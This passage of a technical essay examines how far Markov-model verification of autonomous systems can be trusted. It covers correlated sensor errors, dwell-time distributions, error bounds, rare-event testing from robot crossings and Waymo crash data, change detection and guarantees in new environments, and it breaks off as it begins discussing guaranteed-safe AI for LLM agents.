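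Safety depends on such runs of errors, but developers usually measure errors one image at a time. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception software, gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. If the software repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, the car may misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn into its path. The safety argument therefore needs a formula that links the error rate per image to the probability of a dangerous sequence. If errors are independent, the formula multiplies their probabilities, so a sensor that misses 30% of busy minutes misses three in a row with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, the probability of three in a row is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 19%, although the overall miss rate is still 30%.

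In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues tested the effect of such runs in a driving simulator. The open-source driving software Apollo followed another vehicle to a red light. A two-state Markov chain determined when Apollo could detect that vehicle, so the team could vary the share of time it was detectable separately from the length of the gaps. They ran each combination at least 30 times.

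A higher detection share prevented more collisions, but only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection share, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road. The software detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track of which object it was. When it lost track about half the time, it couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake. The team invented these error patterns instead of measuring them on a real sensor, so the results show that the timing of errors can matter more than their average rate, but not how often real sensors fail this way.

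Runs of errors also make monitoring harder. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), plausibility checks caught more than 95% of brief position errors above 0.4 metres in one scenario. They caught a smaller share as errors became frequent enough to persist across frames.

None of this rules out a Markov model. Piazzoni and colleagues used one to generate the gaps, and a modeller can likewise add the sensor's condition, such as "measuring" or "stuck", to the hidden state. To do so, the modeller has to suspect the dependence and have data on it.

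### How long a busy period lasts

Suppose that in another aisle the forklifts unload one lorry at a time, and that each lorry takes exactly 15 minutes. A modeller finds that the aisle clears in one of every 15 busy minutes, and so sets the probability of clearing in any given minute to 1/15. The model has the correct mean duration, but it gives a busy period a 29% chance of ending within 5 minutes and a 36% chance of lasting more than 15, neither of which ever happens.

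In every Markov chain, the time spent in a state has a *geometric* distribution, whose most likely value is always a single step. Real durations often look different. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) cites a study of beaked whales, whose time spent foraging at the bottom of a deep dive is far from geometric.

One remedy is a *semi-Markov* model, in which a Markov chain determines the next state and each state has its own distribution for how long the process stays there. If these distributions are geometric, the model is an ordinary Markov chain. *Hidden semi-Markov models with inhomogeneous state dwell-time distributions* (2024) explains that with any other distributions the process is generally no longer Markov, because the chance of a change depends on how long the process has already been in its current state.

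The number of extra parameters depends on the duration distribution. The formula in *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) gives three parameters for a two-state model with Poisson durations, the same as for an ordinary hidden Markov model. Negative binomial durations, which also allow the spread to vary, raise this to five. Giving every duration up to 30 minutes its own probability requires 59. When the robot arrives in the middle of a busy period, it also needs a distribution for the time remaining. If every busy period lasts 15 minutes, the robot waits 8 minutes on average, whereas the memoryless model predicts 15.

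The other remedy keeps the Markov chain but splits "busy" into several stages that the aisle passes through in order. With enough stages, a Markov chain can approximate any semi-Markov process as closely as desired. The table shows three versions with a mean of 15 minutes:

| Model of a busy period | Ends within 5 minutes | Lasts more than 15 | Lasts more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 29% | 36% | 13% |
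| Three stages, each with a mean of 5 minutes | 6% | 40% | 4% |
| Fifteen stages of exactly 1 minute | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stages let the modeller keep using standard model checkers, but they multiply the number of states. With three stages for "busy", the warehouse with 30 aisles would have about a billion billion traffic conditions instead of a billion. Even a robot with a perfect sensor can see only that an aisle is busy, not which stage it is in, so its MDP becomes a POMDP.

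Both remedies still assume that successive durations are independent of each other, as the standard semi-Markov model does (*Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026)). To represent a morning rush in which one long busy period follows another, the model would need an additional state.

Whether durations matter depends on the property. In the original aisle, busy periods last 5 minutes on average and quiet ones 10. Three patterns with these means give very different results for the ten-minute deadline:

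| Actual busy periods | Arrivals on which the robot cannot meet the deadline |
|---|---|
| Memoryless, as in the model | 3.6% |
| Always 5 minutes | 0% |
| 80% last 1 minute, 20% last 21 minutes | about 15% |

The robot that crosses blindly has a conflict probability of 0.0073 under all three patterns, because this probability depends only on the share of time the aisle is busy. Crossing after two "clear" readings on arrival gives 0.0025 under all three, because that figure depends only on how often the aisle changes from one minute to the next, which is the same in each case. A model with the wrong form can therefore give a wrong verdict on one strategy and a correct verdict on another.

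### Conditions that no state represents

The table leaves out the night-time cleaning machine. Suppose the machine is in the aisle during 2% of crossings, the sensor cannot detect it, and crossing while it is there causes a conflict with probability 0.1. The robot's conflict probability after two "clear" readings then rises from 0.0025 to about 0.0044, which is above the limit.

If a condition missing from the model is present in a share *m* of crossings, it can change the conflict probability by at most *m*. After two "clear" readings, the conflict probability of the crossing is 0.0005 below its limit. If nothing is known about the missing condition, it might cause a conflict every time, so it must be present in fewer than about one in 1,850 crossings for the verdict to be sure to hold.

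Leahy and colleagues want methods that distinguish a system outside its operating conditions from one whose model describes those conditions wrongly. A robot that meets a cleaning machine could be in either situation. It should leave or stop operating if it is outside its operating conditions, but if the model is wrong, its designers should correct it.

### Drivers who adapt to the robot

Leahy and colleagues also point out that an autonomous system may change its environment. An MDP can represent some of these changes. For example, if drivers brake when the robot edges forward, the modeller can add "edge forward" as an action.

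The harder case is when drivers react to the robot's habits. They may learn over several weeks that the robot always waits for them, and stop slowing down at the crossing. If this raises the conflict probability in a busy aisle from 0.02 to 0.03, the robot that crosses after two "clear" readings will fail. If the drivers instead become more careful and the probability in the aisle falls to 0.01, the robot's own conflict probability falls from 0.0025 to 0.0017. The designer cannot tell from recordings made before the robot's arrival which of these will happen.

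Drivers' adaptation is a particular problem for synthesis, where a model checker compares many strategies using a single table. If drivers would adapt differently to each strategy, the table describes at most how they behave under the strategy in use when the data was recorded. Another strategy may rank highest only because the calculation leaves out how drivers would respond to it.

A modeller could add the drivers' attitude, such as "wary" or "relaxed", as a hidden state, but estimating how it changes would take months of observation. The modeller could instead treat each driver's decision as a choice without a probability, as Junges and colleagues did for the vehicle near the runway. This avoids the estimation but makes the analysis more conservative.

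### How errors accumulate

How wrong may a model be before its verdict is worthless? Let ε be the largest difference, at any moment and after any history, between the model's probability and the true probability for the same set of next states. For a property of the first *T* steps, the possible error in the verdict follows from a short argument:

1. Start the model and the real process in the same state.
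2. Their next-step distributions overlap in at least 1 − ε of their probability, so one can pair up their random outcomes in such a way that both move to the same state with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. Repeat this at every step. The two runs stay together for all *T* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*T*.
4. The property can hold for one run and fail for the other only if they have separated. The two probabilities of the property therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*.

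After *T* steps the bound is 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.01 after 10 steps, 0.095 after 100 and 0.63 after 1,000. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the bound for Markov chains, including those with infinitely many states. A process with memory is also a Markov chain if its state includes its whole history. They also showed that no smaller bound holds in general, because the difference equals the bound when the model never fails and the real system fails with probability ε at each step.

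Their worked example is a weather model with rain and a continuous humidity level. They replaced the humidity with 1,000 bands and computed a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The theory guaranteed an error of at most 0.003, and the actual error was about 0.0004. They could work out ε because they had written the exact model themselves, but a verifier who models a warehouse has no exact model for comparison.

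The phrase "after any history" is essential because comparing long-run averages can make ε look like zero when it is close to 1. For the lorries that take exactly 15 minutes, the average probability of clearing in a minute is exactly 1/15. But in the fifteenth minute the true probability is 1, so ε is 14/15, and the bound guarantees almost nothing after two steps.

The choice of which sets of states to compare also matters. In one of Bian and Abate's examples, the states form a row in which each behaves almost like its neighbour. Under a weaker definition of closeness, used in earlier papers, all of them can count as one group, even though the first state never reaches the goal and the last always does. Two systems can therefore count as close to within any chosen tolerance when one reaches the goal within two steps with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. The same problem can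 arise when a verifier merges neighbouring positions into larger cells.

Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) note in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that the bound approaches 1 too quickly to be useful for long runs. They give another bound for reaching a goal without a time limit, which is ε times the expected number of steps until the run either reaches the goal or can no longer reach it. This bound holds only if the two processes agree on which states have no path to the goal. Otherwise, a process that never reaches the goal can differ by only ε per step from one that certainly does.

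The robot that follows the rule of two or three "clear" readings takes about five steps on average and has a conflict probability of 0.0026. The alternative bound guarantees that this probability stays below 0.003 only if ε is at most about 0.00008, which no realistic amount of observation would establish. But the general bounds are very pessimistic here. If the probability that a quiet aisle turns busy is 0.103 instead of 0.1, the conflict probability after two "clear" readings changes by only about 0.00002. A designer who knows which entry may be wrong should therefore recompute the verdict with that entry changed instead of relying on the general bounds.

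### Ranges around the wrong form

An interval MDP can fail to cover these errors. In the lorry example, suppose the record contains 15,000 busy minutes. The usual 95% range for the probability of clearing in a given minute is then about 0.063 to 0.071. With any fixed value in that range, a busy period has a 28% to 31% chance of ending within 5 minutes, although the true chance is 0. More data would narrow the 28% to 31% range around 29%, making the modeller more certain of a false figure.

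The range measures how precisely the modeller knows the average. To make up for a model of the wrong form, the range would have to contain the true probability at every moment, given everything that has happened before. For the lorries, it would have to run from 0 to 1, which would allow the aisle to stay busy forever.

Ranges can still help when the departures from the assumed form are moderate. Suppose the modeller estimates the probability of clearing separately for each minute since the busy period began, and the estimates fall between 0.1 and 0.3. An interval MDP with that range lets the probability change every minute, so it includes any duration pattern that stays within the range. The robot's mean wait is then guaranteed to be at most 10 minutes. A range that covers both the variation between conditions and the error in each estimate is much wider than one computed from pooled counts.

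### Tests of form on recorded data

Lyons, Arkin and colleagues drove robots past walls and compared the robots' success rates with the model's predictions. This tests the model's form and its numbers together, so a good match may hide errors that cancel each other out. Statisticians have also tested the form by itself.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, test the Markov assumption that the past adds nothing to a prediction once the present state is known. One machine-learning program predicts the next state from the present one, and another infers the previous state from the present one. The test multiplies their errors. If the process is Markov, the errors are unrelated and their products average about zero, even if only one of the two programs is accurate. An average far from zero means the past contains useful information that the state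 leaves out. The analyst then adds the previous step to the state and repeats the test.

They applied the test to data from six people with type 1 diabetes, recorded over eight weeks. The state for each hour contained the person's average blood glucose, meals and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The test rejected the Markov property when the state included one, two or three hours of history (*p*-values of 0, 0 and 0.001), but not when it included four (*p* = 0.068).

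The form of the model also affected decisions. Shi and colleagues computed insulin strategies from three people's data and estimated the strategies' value on the other three, for all 20 ways of dividing the group. The estimated value was −90.8 with one hour of history and −52.6 with four, where higher is better. Eight hours gave −54.9, so the evidence that one hour is too little is much stronger than the evidence for exactly four. A test on a larger sample might also have rejected four hours.

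If the state is hidden, rejecting the Markov property for the observations does not refute the hidden Markov model. In one simulated game, a player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears correctly 70% of the time. In most sets of trials, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time, at a 10% significance level. The rejections were correct, because what the player hears is not Markov, however many past observations the state includes. The aisle's sensor reports are not Markov either, so a proper test of the hidden Markov model needs a record of the aisle's true condition.

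A more flexible form can also fit worse. *Bayesian Approximations to Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Telemetric Monitoring of Physical Activity* (2020) compared three duration distributions on data from an activity monitor. Negative binomial durations fitted better than the geometric durations of an ordinary hidden Markov model, but Poisson durations fitted worst. The geometric and negative binomial models assigned similar activity levels to the recording, while the Poisson model assigned significantly different ones. An engineer who replaces a memoryless model should therefore test the replacement too. The study shows how to test a model's form, but its data come from human physical activity, so it doesn't show how well a Markov chain describes forklift drivers.

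### How each position can reply

Supporters of one calibrated model can answer that most of these faults can be repaired within the same mathematics, by adding states for stuck sensors, unloading stages and cleaning machines. This works only for faults somebody has thought of, and each repair adds states and parameters to estimate. Supporters can also point out that some verdicts, like the one on the blind robot, hold even when the model's form is wrong.

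Those who prefer sets of models can include models of different forms, such as one with independent sensor errors and one with repeated readings, and require the property to hold in both. The robot that crosses after two "clear" readings would fail this requirement. This is more useful than widening the ranges of a single form, but the set still contains only the forms the modeller listed.

The proof that a robot never starts to cross while it believes there is traffic holds for every pattern of sensor errors and every duration. The question of form does not arise for this proof because the proved property does not involve how often conflicts happen. Monitoring helps if the assumption is about something measurable, such as "no busy period lasts more than 20 minutes". However, Leahy and colleagues warn that current runtime monitors and detectors of unusual inputs are not designed to detect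 when a model no longer describes its environment.

Bounds on behaviour are most useful in proofs that consider the worst case. For example, requiring that the robot can clear the aisle before the nearest forklift arrives works for any traffic pattern, provided that forklifts keep to their speed limit and the robot measures their distance correctly. Repeated sensor errors can violate the second assumption, and putting a cap on the probability that behaviour exceeds those bounds raises every question about the model's form again.

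### An experiment for the aisle

Counting conflicts would test the model's form directly, but conflicts are too rare to reveal a wrong form quickly. Bian and Abate prove a result that helps in choosing a better measurement. Suppose a fair coin picks one of two models, and an observer sees a recording from it. If *d* is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any observable event, the observer's best rule guesses the right model with probability 1/2 + *d*/2.

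An observer who sees only whether a crossing caused a conflict would distinguish a sensor whose second reading always copies its first from an independent sensor 50.1% of the time, barely better than chance. An observer who sees both readings would be right 65% of the time, because a copying sensor never gives two different readings.

The experiment should therefore measure something that happens often and that the verdict depends on. For the aisle, a person or a ceiling camera can record the true condition each time the robot gets two "clear" readings on arrival, whether or not it then crosses. Under the model, the aisle would be busy in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 20% for a copying sensor and a limit of 10.5%. About 50 such arrivals would usually be enough to distinguish 7.7% from 20%. If the model is right, showing that the share is below 10.5% would take roughly 700 such arrivals.

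If the share is too high, the same recording helps find the cause. If the sensor's errors are independent, it misses 30% of the busy minutes that directly follow a missed one. If the errors repeat just often enough to make the crossing fail, it misses about 43%. The recording also shows how long busy periods last and how many arrivals miss the ten-minute deadline.

To test whether drivers adapt, the designers have to run the robot in the aisle under its final rule for long enough that the drivers get used to it. They could alternate several weeks with the robot and several without, and compare how fast the forklifts approach the crossing. If the drivers speed up during the weeks with the robot, the designers should measure the conflict probabilities again under those conditions before relying on the verdict.

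## Whether data can reveal rare events and change

Once the forklift drivers are used to the robot, its designers need to measure the conflict probabilities again. How long that takes depends mostly on how small a probability they want to establish.

### Counting crossings without a conflict

If crossings are independent and each causes a conflict with probability *p*, the chance of *n* crossings in a row without a conflict is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *n* is large enough to bring this chance down to 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true probability is below *p*. Solving for *n* gives the number of conflict-free crossings that a designer needs for 95% confidence:

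*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*

Showing that the conflict probability is below 0.001 requires the robot to make 2,995 crossings without a conflict. At 100 crossings a day, that takes a month. A target ten times stricter requires ten times as many crossings, so 0.0001 takes ten months and 0.00001 takes more than eight years.

A safe robot can easily fail this test. For the aisle's limit of 0.003, the formula requires 998 crossings without a conflict. Even a robot with a perfect sensor and a conflict probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of at least one conflict in that many crossings. If the designer lengthens the trial to about 3,050 crossings and allows up to four conflicts, the confidence is still 95%, and this robot passes four times out of five.

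The robot that waits for two or three "clear" readings has a conflict probability of 0.0026, which is much closer to the limit. To have the same chance of passing, it would need roughly 100,000 crossings, which would take nearly three years.

### Driverless cars on public roads

In *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same hundred cars about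 500 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. Demonstrating a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million miles, and Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million when they wrote. Demonstrating the same improvement in the death rate would take far more driving, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. They recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations that adapt to new evidence.

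Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since passed that distance by carrying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts |
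|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 (82%) |
| An airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 (82%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 (95%) |

The last row implies about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Chance alone cannot plausibly explain this gap. The differences have also been stable. Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians in an earlier comparison over 56.7 million miles, and the current figure is 93%.

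The data on deaths are much weaker. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would have an average of only three deaths in 271 million miles, and a 5% chance of none. Waymo's fleet has been involved in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and was struck by another car, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Even if this were the only death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show a rate below the human one, because the calculation counts deaths regardless of fault.

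The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, made an independent comparison on a smaller data set of about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Carrier Management (2026) lists the results by city, which range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

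Both comparisons need a fair human benchmark. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* mentions the time of day as one remaining difference and adds that these cities get almost no snow. In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) wrote that the miles count only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

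Conditions can also change after the data are collected. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, even though federal records showed no Waymo crash in Phoenix connected with freeway construction.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to the same mailing list raises a different objection to the RAND calculation. Every company takes many precautions before putting a car on the road, so it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence its engineers already had. The Bayesian method for one-off events takes this approach. For 500 crossings without a conflict and 90% prior confidence that conflicts are impossible, it estimates the conflict probability to be below 0.0001, while the formula above shows only that it is below 0.006. The prior confidence must be justified with other evidence.

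### Simulating rare events more often

A simulator can run crossings much faster than a robot, but it still needs many of them to estimate the probability of a rare event. According to the table of probabilities, a crossing after two "clear" readings causes a conflict with probability 0.0025. A simulator that draws crossings from the table needs about 40,500 of them to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) shows that the required number grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

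*Importance sampling* makes dangerous cases more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Each simulated crossing with a conflict counts as a *weight*, which is its probability under the model divided by its probability in the simulation, and all other crossings count as 0. The average over all crossings is an unbiased estimate of the conflict probability under the model.

Suppose the simulator makes the aisle busy half the time and causes a conflict in half of all crossings, whether the aisle is busy or quiet:

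| Case | Probability under the model | Probability in the simulation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, conflict | 1/13 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0015 | 0.25 | 0.0062 |
| Quiet, conflict | 12/13 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0009 | 0.25 | 0.0037 |

The average is 0.25 × 0.0062 + 0.25 × 0.0037, or 0.0025 as before. About 113 simulated crossings now give the same accuracy as 40,500 did. For a car in traffic, the procedure in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) draws the starting conditions from the altered distribution, simulates the drive and applies the weight only if the drive becomes dangerous. Engineers can also learn from the dangerous drives which conditions lead to trouble.

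All of this saves computing time but adds no knowledge about the warehouse. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) derives an estimate that is unbiased for the distribution the modeller assumed. If the probability of a conflict in a busy aisle is actually 0.03, the simulation still converges on 0.0025 instead of the true figure of 0.0032. If the model leaves out the night-time cleaning machine, no amount of sampling will produce a collision with it.

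The assumed distribution matters most in its tails, where modellers have the least data. Suppose forklift speeds have a mean of 1.5 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.3. Under a normal distribution, about 3 forklifts in 100,000 exceed 2.7 metres per second. Under a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, and the same mean and standard deviation, about 180 do. A few hundred recorded speeds would probably not show which distribution is right. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) notes that an earlier method assumed a normal distribution for the positions and speeds of nearby cars relative to the automated one. It replaces this assumption with a more flexible distribution of dangerous situations, learned by a neural network, but still needs data that represent real traffic.

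Accelerated tests on a physical robot have a similar weakness. The designers could send a forklift down the aisle during every trial crossing and collect 500 busy crossings in a few days. They would then have to multiply the result by the share of real crossings that happen in a busy aisle to get a probability for normal operation. That share is 1/13 if the sensor's errors are independent but 0.2 if its second reading copies the first, and the robot passes under only one of these assumptions. The drivers may also be more careful when they know they are part of a test.

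### Noticing that a rate has changed

Suppose that a new delivery schedule doubles the chance that a quiet aisle turns busy in the next minute, from 0.1 to 0.2. Two "clear" readings would then leave a conflict probability of 0.0039, and the robot would no longer meet its limit. If a camera records the aisle's true condition, a *change-point detector* can look for such a change. A common version is the cumulative sum, which works as follows:

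1. Start a score at 0.
2. After each quiet minute, add the logarithm of the probability of what happened under the new rate, divided by its probability under the old rate. This adds 0.69 if the aisle turned busy and subtracts 0.12 if it stayed quiet.
3. If the score is below 0, set it back to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Under the old rate, the score tends to fall and keeps returning to 0. Under the new rate, it rises by about 0.044 per quiet minute on average. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach:

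| Average time between false alarms (quiet minutes) | Average delay in detecting the change (quiet minutes) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 60 |
| 10,000 | about 110 |
| 100,000 | about 160 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 50 quiet minutes of delay. With the middle setting, a warehouse that runs day and night would have a false alarm about every ten days and detect the new schedule in less than four hours.

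Small changes take much longer to find. If the chance rises only from 0.1 to 0.12, the average delay at the same false-alarm rate is about 1,060 quiet minutes, or more than a day. The designer also has to decide in advance which new chance the detector is set for. Running several detectors set for different chances avoids relying on a single guess but produces more false alarms.

Changes in the probability of rare events are the hardest to detect. Suppose the drivers stop slowing down, and the conflict probability in a busy aisle rises from 0.02 to 0.03. A detector that gives one false alarm per 10,000 busy crossings needs about 1,000 busy crossings, including about 30 conflicts, to detect the change. About one in 13 of the robot's crossings is busy, so at 100 crossings a day detection would take more than four months. Measuring how fast the forklifts approach would probably reveal the change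 in behaviour much sooner, but it would not give the new conflict probability.

Without a camera, the detector has to work from the sensor's reports. It can run the forward algorithm twice, once with the old table and once with the new one, and after each reading add the logarithm of the ratio between the two values of *K* to a running total. Detection takes longer because the sensor's errors hide part of the change.

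### A guarantee that depends on a test in the new environment

A change-point detector compares present and past data from one environment. Engineers who move a robot to another warehouse want to know whether the old proof still applies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking this. The method builds an interval MDP from data in one environment, verifies it, and then uses data from a new environment to compute how likely the model is to cover that environment too.

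The method applies to a system that estimates its own state from images or other sensor data and acts on the estimate. Peper and colleagues assume that they know the control program and the equations of motion, so the only unknown is how the estimates are distributed in each true state. They divide the states and the estimates into cells. For each state cell, they count how often each estimate occurs in the recorded data and turn the counts into Clopper–Pearson ranges. For each combination of a state cell and an estimate cell, they compute the motion from the corners of the cells and allow every next cell in the resulting region. The result is an interval MDP, which is conservative because it uses ranges of probabilities and leaves open which of the possible next cells the system enters.

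In the second step, PRISM computes the lowest probability, over all models in the set, that the system meets its requirement. If this value is 1 − β, and the data give confidence 1 − α that the interval MDP contains the real system, the result is a *nested* guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α, the real system meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β.

The third step replaces α with a figure for the new environment. It starts from a uniform prior over the possible distributions of estimates in each state cell and updates it with counts from the new environment. It then draws many distributions from the posterior and calculates the share that lie inside the old ranges. This share is 1 − γ, the confidence that the old model covers the cell in the new environment. If the old model covers all the cells, the old safety bound still applies, so the new guarantee is that, with confidence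 1 − γ, the system meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β.

The aisle's sensor shows how this works with a single unknown. Suppose the sensor missed traffic in 300 of 1,000 busy minutes in the first warehouse. The 95% range for its miss rate is 0.272 to 0.330. If the other numbers are fixed, the conflict probability after two "clear" readings is at most 0.0027 anywhere in that range, so the robot passes. The designers then record the sensor in a second warehouse:

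| Busy minutes in the new warehouse | Missed | Confidence that the old range still holds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | about 63% |
| 2,000 | 600 | over 99% |
| 200 | 80 | about 2% |

The bound is 0.0027 in every row, and only the confidence in it changes. The first two rows have the same observed miss rate as the old warehouse, so the 63% confidence reflects a lack of data, while the 2% confidence is evidence of a real difference. A designer who saw only the confidence figure could not tell these two problems apart.

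Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In one, an agent starts at a corner of a 12-by-12-unit square and must come within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but sees the waypoint's position with random errors. The team divided the square into 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each. With α = 0.05, PRISM guaranteed a success probability between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the starting position.

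They then moved the estimates by a constant offset to create new environments:

| Environment | Measured success rate | Confidence that the model still covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four data sets | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Offset of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| Offset of 2.70 | 17.6% | 0 |
| Offset of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

All ten environments with an offset of 2.45 or more scored 0, so the test separated them perfectly from the unchanged one. However, the team left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model. Operators would soon notice a change that halves the success rate, even without the test. The experiment does not show whether the test can detect a moderate change that matters for safety.

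The other system was the *mountain car*, a standard test problem in which a car must build up momentum to climb a steep hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The model had 1,008 cells, with 100 observations in each. For two starting states, PRISM computed a guaranteed probability of 0.9991 that the car would reach the goal within 200 steps, but in both states the car was already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed. Peper and colleagues report no test of this model with a different noise level.

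Both systems showed a trade-off between the two parts of the guarantee. A smaller α gives wider ranges, which are more likely to cover a new environment but allow worse behaviour, so the proved probability of success falls. In one comparison on the waypoint system, shrinking the cells from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the proved success probability from 0.036 to 0.9998 and lowered the confidence from 0.464 to 0.406. Peper and colleagues do not explain why 0.9998 is so much higher than their main results of 0.69 to 0.84, which also used 0.5-unit cells.

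The theorem also requires the model to cover the new environment in every cell, but the experiments report the median confidence over all cells. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with few data would make the lowest value very small. A median of 0.7 gives little information about the worst half of the cells. Because the method updates each cell separately, even a confidence of 0.999 in each of 576 cells gives only about 56% confidence that the model covers the new environment in all of them. The test is therefore useful as a warning that the environment has changed, but the published numbers do not yet establish the theorem's guarantee. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating the test on the states that matter most for the verified property, which would probably help.

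### What can be claimed from 500 crossings

Suppose a robot has crossed the aisle 500 times without a conflict, and its designers have no other data on conflicts. The probability of a conflict on each crossing could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.006.

A single calibrated model can still give a precise figure, because traffic and sensor readings are common enough to measure well in a few days. The probabilities of conflict when the aisle is quiet and when it is busy would have to come from another warehouse or an expert. The resulting model may be the best guess available and is useful for comparing designs, but the 500 crossings provide little evidence that it is correct.

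A set of models that fit the record includes some that meet the limit of 0.003 and some that violate it. Anyone using the set would have to either withhold approval or add prior knowledge and justify that knowledge.

Proving that a robot never starts to cross while it believes there is traffic requires no data from crossings, which is a great advantage when data are scarce. But the proof does not help anyone decide whether conflicts are rare enough.

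Bounds on behaviour have the same problem, because a claim that something never happens is also a claim about a rare event. The aisle's invariant, for example, requires that forklifts stay below 2.5 metres per second. If 3,000 observed forklifts all stay within the limit, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 exceed it. A mechanical speed limiter on every forklift would be much better evidence, because engineers can inspect how it works instead of inferring the limit from observations.

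### Settling a disputed estimate

Suppose one team claims that crossing after two "clear" readings causes a conflict with probability 0.0025, and another suspects that the sensor copies its first reading, which would raise the probability to 0.0048. Deciding between them by counting conflicts, with a 5% chance of error either way, would take about 7,300 such crossings. With the same chance of error, a camera that records how often the aisle is busy at that moment would need only about 80 arrivals. The teams should agree before the test which results would prove each of them wrong.

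This shortcut fails if the teams disagree about the probability of a conflict in a busy aisle, because the conflict is itself the rare event. Near misses are more common and can provide early evidence, but only if both teams agree on how often a near miss turns into a conflict. The road data have the same problem. Waymo's 95% reduction covers serious injuries and deaths together, and it suggests that deaths are reduced too. That would be misleading if driverless cars' few serious crashes are deadlier than those of human drivers, and only more miles can rule that out.

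Someone also has to collect the data consistently for as long as the system operates. According to CBT News, IIHS's president said the present federal system is not good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets expand widely. The institute's researchers had to classify crashes from written descriptions, a method that their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

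## Environment models for AI agents that act through software

The robots in the earlier examples work in walled spaces where nothing moves faster than a known speed. Suppose the warehouse also uses a software agent that reads suppliers' emails, books delivery slots on their websites and answers their questions. The agent is built around a *large language model* (LLM), a neural network that produces text. A program turns this text into actions, such as sending an email or opening a web page, and returns the results to the LLM, which then picks the next action.

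Six numbers describe the forklift aisle, but the booking agent's environment includes every email anyone might send it, the suppliers' computer systems and the people who read its replies. Nobody can list all these conditions, and some of the people who write to the agent may want it to misbehave.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious case for verifying such agents comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Wing, who asked in 2001 where the probabilities would come from, is one of the co-authors, and so is Seshia. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

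- A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world. It has to cover every future effect that matters for safety, if feasible by overestimating what could happen.
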